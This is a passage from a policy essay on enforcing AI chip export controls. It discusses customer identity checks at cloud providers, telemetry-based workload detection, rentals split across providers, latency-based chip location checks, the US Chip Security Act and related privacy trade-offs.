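*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports a second round of approaches to agents, made in 2020 and 2021. Agents offered a company without requiring any identification in response to 10 percent of about 5,400 approaches, compared with 8.7 percent in the first round. The two rounds used different pools of agents, so the increase is weak evidence that compliance declined, but the results give no sign that a decade of stricter ownership laws had helped.

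Egan and Heim wanted cloud providers to verify large customers against government registers, which helps only if the registrar has verified the entries. Public registers of company owners often recorded whatever people declared, and Britain's included an owner called Mr Jesus Christ who lived in "Heaven".

In *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) set up real shell companies and asked the world's internationally connected banks for accounts. The banks barely distinguished high-risk from low-risk customers, if at all. This is a problem for any scheme that lets each provider match its checks to the risk, as BIS's proposal does.

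These results do not carry over directly to large cloud contracts. An agent sells a cheap product by email to strangers, whereas a cloud provider has few customers who rent 1,000 H100s, at about $17.5 million a year, and can afford to investigate each one. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) suggests borrowing the "enhanced due diligence" that banks use for risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a company's owners. But a provider that might lose such a contract has a much stronger reason to avoid awkward questions than an agent who might lose a few hundred dollars.

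I think the experiment is more informative about the customer's side of the contract. A front company with genuine papers and no traceable owner was cheap and fairly easy to get. A cloud provider can use those papers to confirm that the company exists, but may have no document showing who controls the company. The provider then has to decide whether to turn away a customer who can pay.

Technical clues are of limited help in checking customers. Providers often record the language and time zone of a user's device, but Singapore, Malaysia and China all keep the same time, and Mandarin is an official language of Singapore.

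### What a provider can tell from power, traffic and bills

Cloud providers do not normally look at their customers' code or data, and their contracts usually forbid it without permission. They still collect a good deal of information for billing and maintenance. In interviews in 2023 and 2024, six providers told Heim and colleagues that they often used this information to understand what customers were running.

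| What the provider has | What it can indicate | Can the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bills: type and number of chips, hours of use | The most computing the customer can have done | Hardly |
| Readings from the cluster: power use, traffic between machines | Whether many chips are working on one job | Yes, probably at a cost in speed |
| Readings from each machine: how busy its chips and memory are | The kind of job, and a better count of operations | Yes, probably at a cost in speed |
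| The customer's code and data | What the model is and what it is for | The provider does not normally see them |

For example, if readings from the machines show that 1,000 H100s ran at 40 percent of full speed for 90 days, the provider can lower its estimate from 7.7 × 10^24 operations, the maximum calculated from the customer's bill, to about 3.1 × 10^24.

A large training run looks different from a service that answers users' questions. Heim and colleagues expected a leading training run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate. The chips would exchange data in regular patterns because they have to keep combining their results. They would have little contact with the internet. A chatbot exchanges messages constantly with users and is usually busier during the day than at night.

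Researchers have trained programs to recognise computing jobs from such readings. One set of classifiers, using data on more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT computing cluster, distinguished ten types of AI model with 95 percent accuracy. Other researchers have reached similar accuracy on other kinds of jobs, in some cases from power consumption alone.

These results are encouraging but come from easy conditions. The researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and nobody was trying to deceive them. An error rate of 5 percent is also high if each flagged customer is reported to a regulator. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large customers, 10 of whom are training a leading model, and the classifier is wrong about 5 percent of each group. It would correctly flag 9 or 10 customers and wrongly flag about 50, so more than four out of five reports would be mistaken. Heim and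 colleagues therefore suggest asking customers to declare their workloads, using the classifier to test the declarations, and following up the doubtful cases.

The signs that a customer is training a model also change as AI develops. Developers now devote much more of their training to reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and learns from their scores. A model also produces answers when it serves users, so this stage looks less like the training that Heim and colleagues described. The provider could still notice that the answers never leave the data centre.

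The recommender exemption in the November rule raises a harder problem because a provider would have to distinguish language models from recommendation systems running on the same kind of chip. The MIT result is relevant because it concerned types of model, but some newer recommendation systems have much the same design as language models. A customer could also disguise a language model by making it behave less typically, although Heim and colleagues expect this to waste computing power. On a rental of $17.5 million a year, a 10 percent loss would cost $1.75 million, which a company with no other source of chips might accept.

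Power and traffic readings don't show what a model is for, because a model that designs medicines could produce the same readings as one that designs poisons.

### Customers who use several providers

Heim and colleagues recommend recording customers' rate of computing use as well as their total use, to detect those who split their work among providers. A developer who trains a model for a month at each of three providers may stay below a limit on total operations at all three, but each provider would see an unusually fast cluster.

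Splitting one training run among many providers at once is harder. Heim and colleagues argue that if a government sets its threshold slightly above the compute used for the largest existing models, the next generation will need about ten times the threshold. Its developer would need more than ten providers to stay below the threshold at each, and few companies have clusters large enough to handle such a share.

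That argument works for a threshold such as 10^26 operations but not for the November 2026 rule, because its limit is about 758 H100s, which many providers can supply. The company in the earlier example, with 750 H100s at each of ten unlinked sites, would have a combined TPP of about 119 million, almost ten times the limit.

Working out how many chips a company had rented in total would require combining the records of all the operators it used. Those records would need to include at least the customer's verified owner, the type and number of chips, and the dates. If the company had rented through ten subsidiaries and each operator had recorded only the subsidiary's name, the combined list would show ten small customers. The total would therefore be accurate only if each operator had correctly identified the owner. The ten rentals would not become illegal just because the list was accurate.

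### Timing a chip's reply

Governments can find out where a chip is by inspecting the building, by asking the chip's owner, or by measuring how quickly the chip responds to a message. The last method works because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Without the signature, an ordinary computer in Malaysia could respond in place of a chip in Shanghai.

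Suppose the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds. The signal had to travel both ways, so it spent at most 5 milliseconds on the way to the chip. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond:

300 km per millisecond × 5 milliseconds = 1,500 km

The chip is therefore within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The limit is 1,000 kilometres at the slower speed of a signal in optical fibre, as with the VPN relays described earlier. The larger figure is safer because a radio link can be faster than fibre. In practice, the chip is usually much closer than either limit, because cables do not run straight and network equipment adds delay.

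If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it cannot be in mainland China. Even Hainan, China's southern island province, is nearly 2,000 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 25 milliseconds to reply, or 38 over fibre. The test is less useful close to a border. Hanoi is only about 150 kilometres from China, so a server there could rule out a chip across the border only if the reply arrived within about a millisecond. Ordinary network delays could prevent even a chip in Vietnam from replying that quickly.

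An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its replies, but cannot make it seem closer. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, as long as its secret key has not leaked. A slow reply may mean that the chip has moved or that the network is busy. If there is no reply, a smuggler may have the chip, it may have broken down, or the operator may keep its machines off the internet. The test has to be repeated, because a chip that was in Johor in March could be in Shanghai in April.

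### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require some form of location check, is close to passing. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and in March 2026 a House committee approved the text that Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Secretary would have to require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that helps show whether anyone has illegally diverted them.

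The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections and company statements as alternatives to a timing test. A signed statement that the chips are still in Malaysia would add little to what BIS can already ask for.

Rehman, who is not a lawyer, objects that the committee's text refers to "periodic" inspections but does not require them to be unannounced. This seems right, since an operator who knows the date can borrow machines to replace missing ones. Surprise inspections could also be fairly cheap. If 10 percent of an operator's chips are missing, an inspector who asks to see 30 chips picked at random from the delivery records has about a 96 percent chance of picking at least one missing chip (1 − 0.9^30).

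On 8 December 2026 negotiators released a version of the annual defence bill that includes the Chip Security Act. Both chambers still had to vote on it, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reports that Bloomberg expected the new export controls to pass within days. The Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over rentals, is not among the three bills these reports name.

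The chip industry has questioned whether location checks would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could do it. Newsroom America notes that Nvidia never put this in writing and did not comment.

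Nvidia had already developed something similar by December 2025, when it announced optional monitoring software for data-centre operators. Reuters reported that the software could estimate a chip's location from the delay in communications with Nvidia's servers. This suggests the basic method is practical when the operator cooperates. Smugglers have no reason to install optional software, so its effect on smuggling depends on whether suppliers or governments require it.

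### Knowing where a chip is doesn't show who is using it

The 36,000 B200s that ByteDance reportedly rents in Malaysia and the 1,000 H100s that the Shanghai company rents there would pass every location test, because they are supposed to be in Malaysia. A chip in Johor sends the same response wherever its user is, and its signature identifies the chip but not the customer renting it. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* accordingly treats location checks as a response to large-scale smuggling.

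Location checks would have been more useful in the Megaspeed case. Regular signed replies from the chips could have shown which of the roughly 50,000 missing ones were in a warehouse, which were at another site and which had stopped sending replies. They would not have shown who was renting the rest of the company's chips.

### Privacy, cost and ways to reveal less

Identity checks create records that can harm the people in them. The Internet Freedom Foundation's *CERT-In Guidelines on Cybersecurity* called on India to withdraw its directions because they risked enabling state surveillance and would make companies keep data longer than necessary. The group also complained that CERT-In had not consulted the public. CERT-In says it consulted stakeholders on a draft in March 2022. Both accounts may be true if CERT-In consulted companies privately.

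A high threshold like the one Egan and Heim proposed would reduce this harm and the cost, but it would miss customers who split their rentals into small pieces.

Governments also worry about other governments seeing the records. Heim and colleagues suggest that an American provider could report a customer from an allied country to that country's government, which would then share some of the information with the US government. If the customer were the Shanghai company's Singapore subsidiary, the provider might report to Singapore, whose ministers have said it has no duty to enforce such controls.

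Shared records could reveal commercial secrets, such as when a developer has started training a new model. Providers could limit this by sending a trusted body a coded identifier for each customer's verified owner and the customer's chip count. The body would add up each owner's chips and reveal a name only if the total passed the threshold. This would protect small customers quite well, but every provider would have to identify the same owner in the same way. The antitrust risk that Egan and Heim raised would remain.

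Power and traffic readings reveal less than code or data, but they can still expose something about a customer's work. Heim and colleagues want providers to state in their contracts what they collect and how they use it. For more detailed checks, they point to confidential computing, in which a chip runs a program in a sealed area that even the data-centre operator cannot read. The chip computes and signs a digital fingerprint of the program. A regulator who knows the fingerprint of an approved safety test can confirm that the developer ran that test, without seeing the model.

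Chips such as the H100 already have the necessary hardware, but in 2024 nobody had fully proved these methods in commercial use. Methods for checking a training run were also less developed than those for testing a finished model. Customers would have to accept any loss of speed, and the regulator would have to trust the chip's maker, which for most of these chips is Nvidia.

Critics of location checks often object to American chips sending anyone information about themselves. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected tracking and remote shutdown features in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that its chips had any back doors. A timing test needs no shutdown feature and no access to the customer's work. The server records only which chip replied and how quickly, and could report only whether the chip was within 1,000 kilometres of Singapore. An operator in Johor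 who is worried about its customers' data might accept that, but a foreign government that does not want Washington checking on its data centres probably would not.
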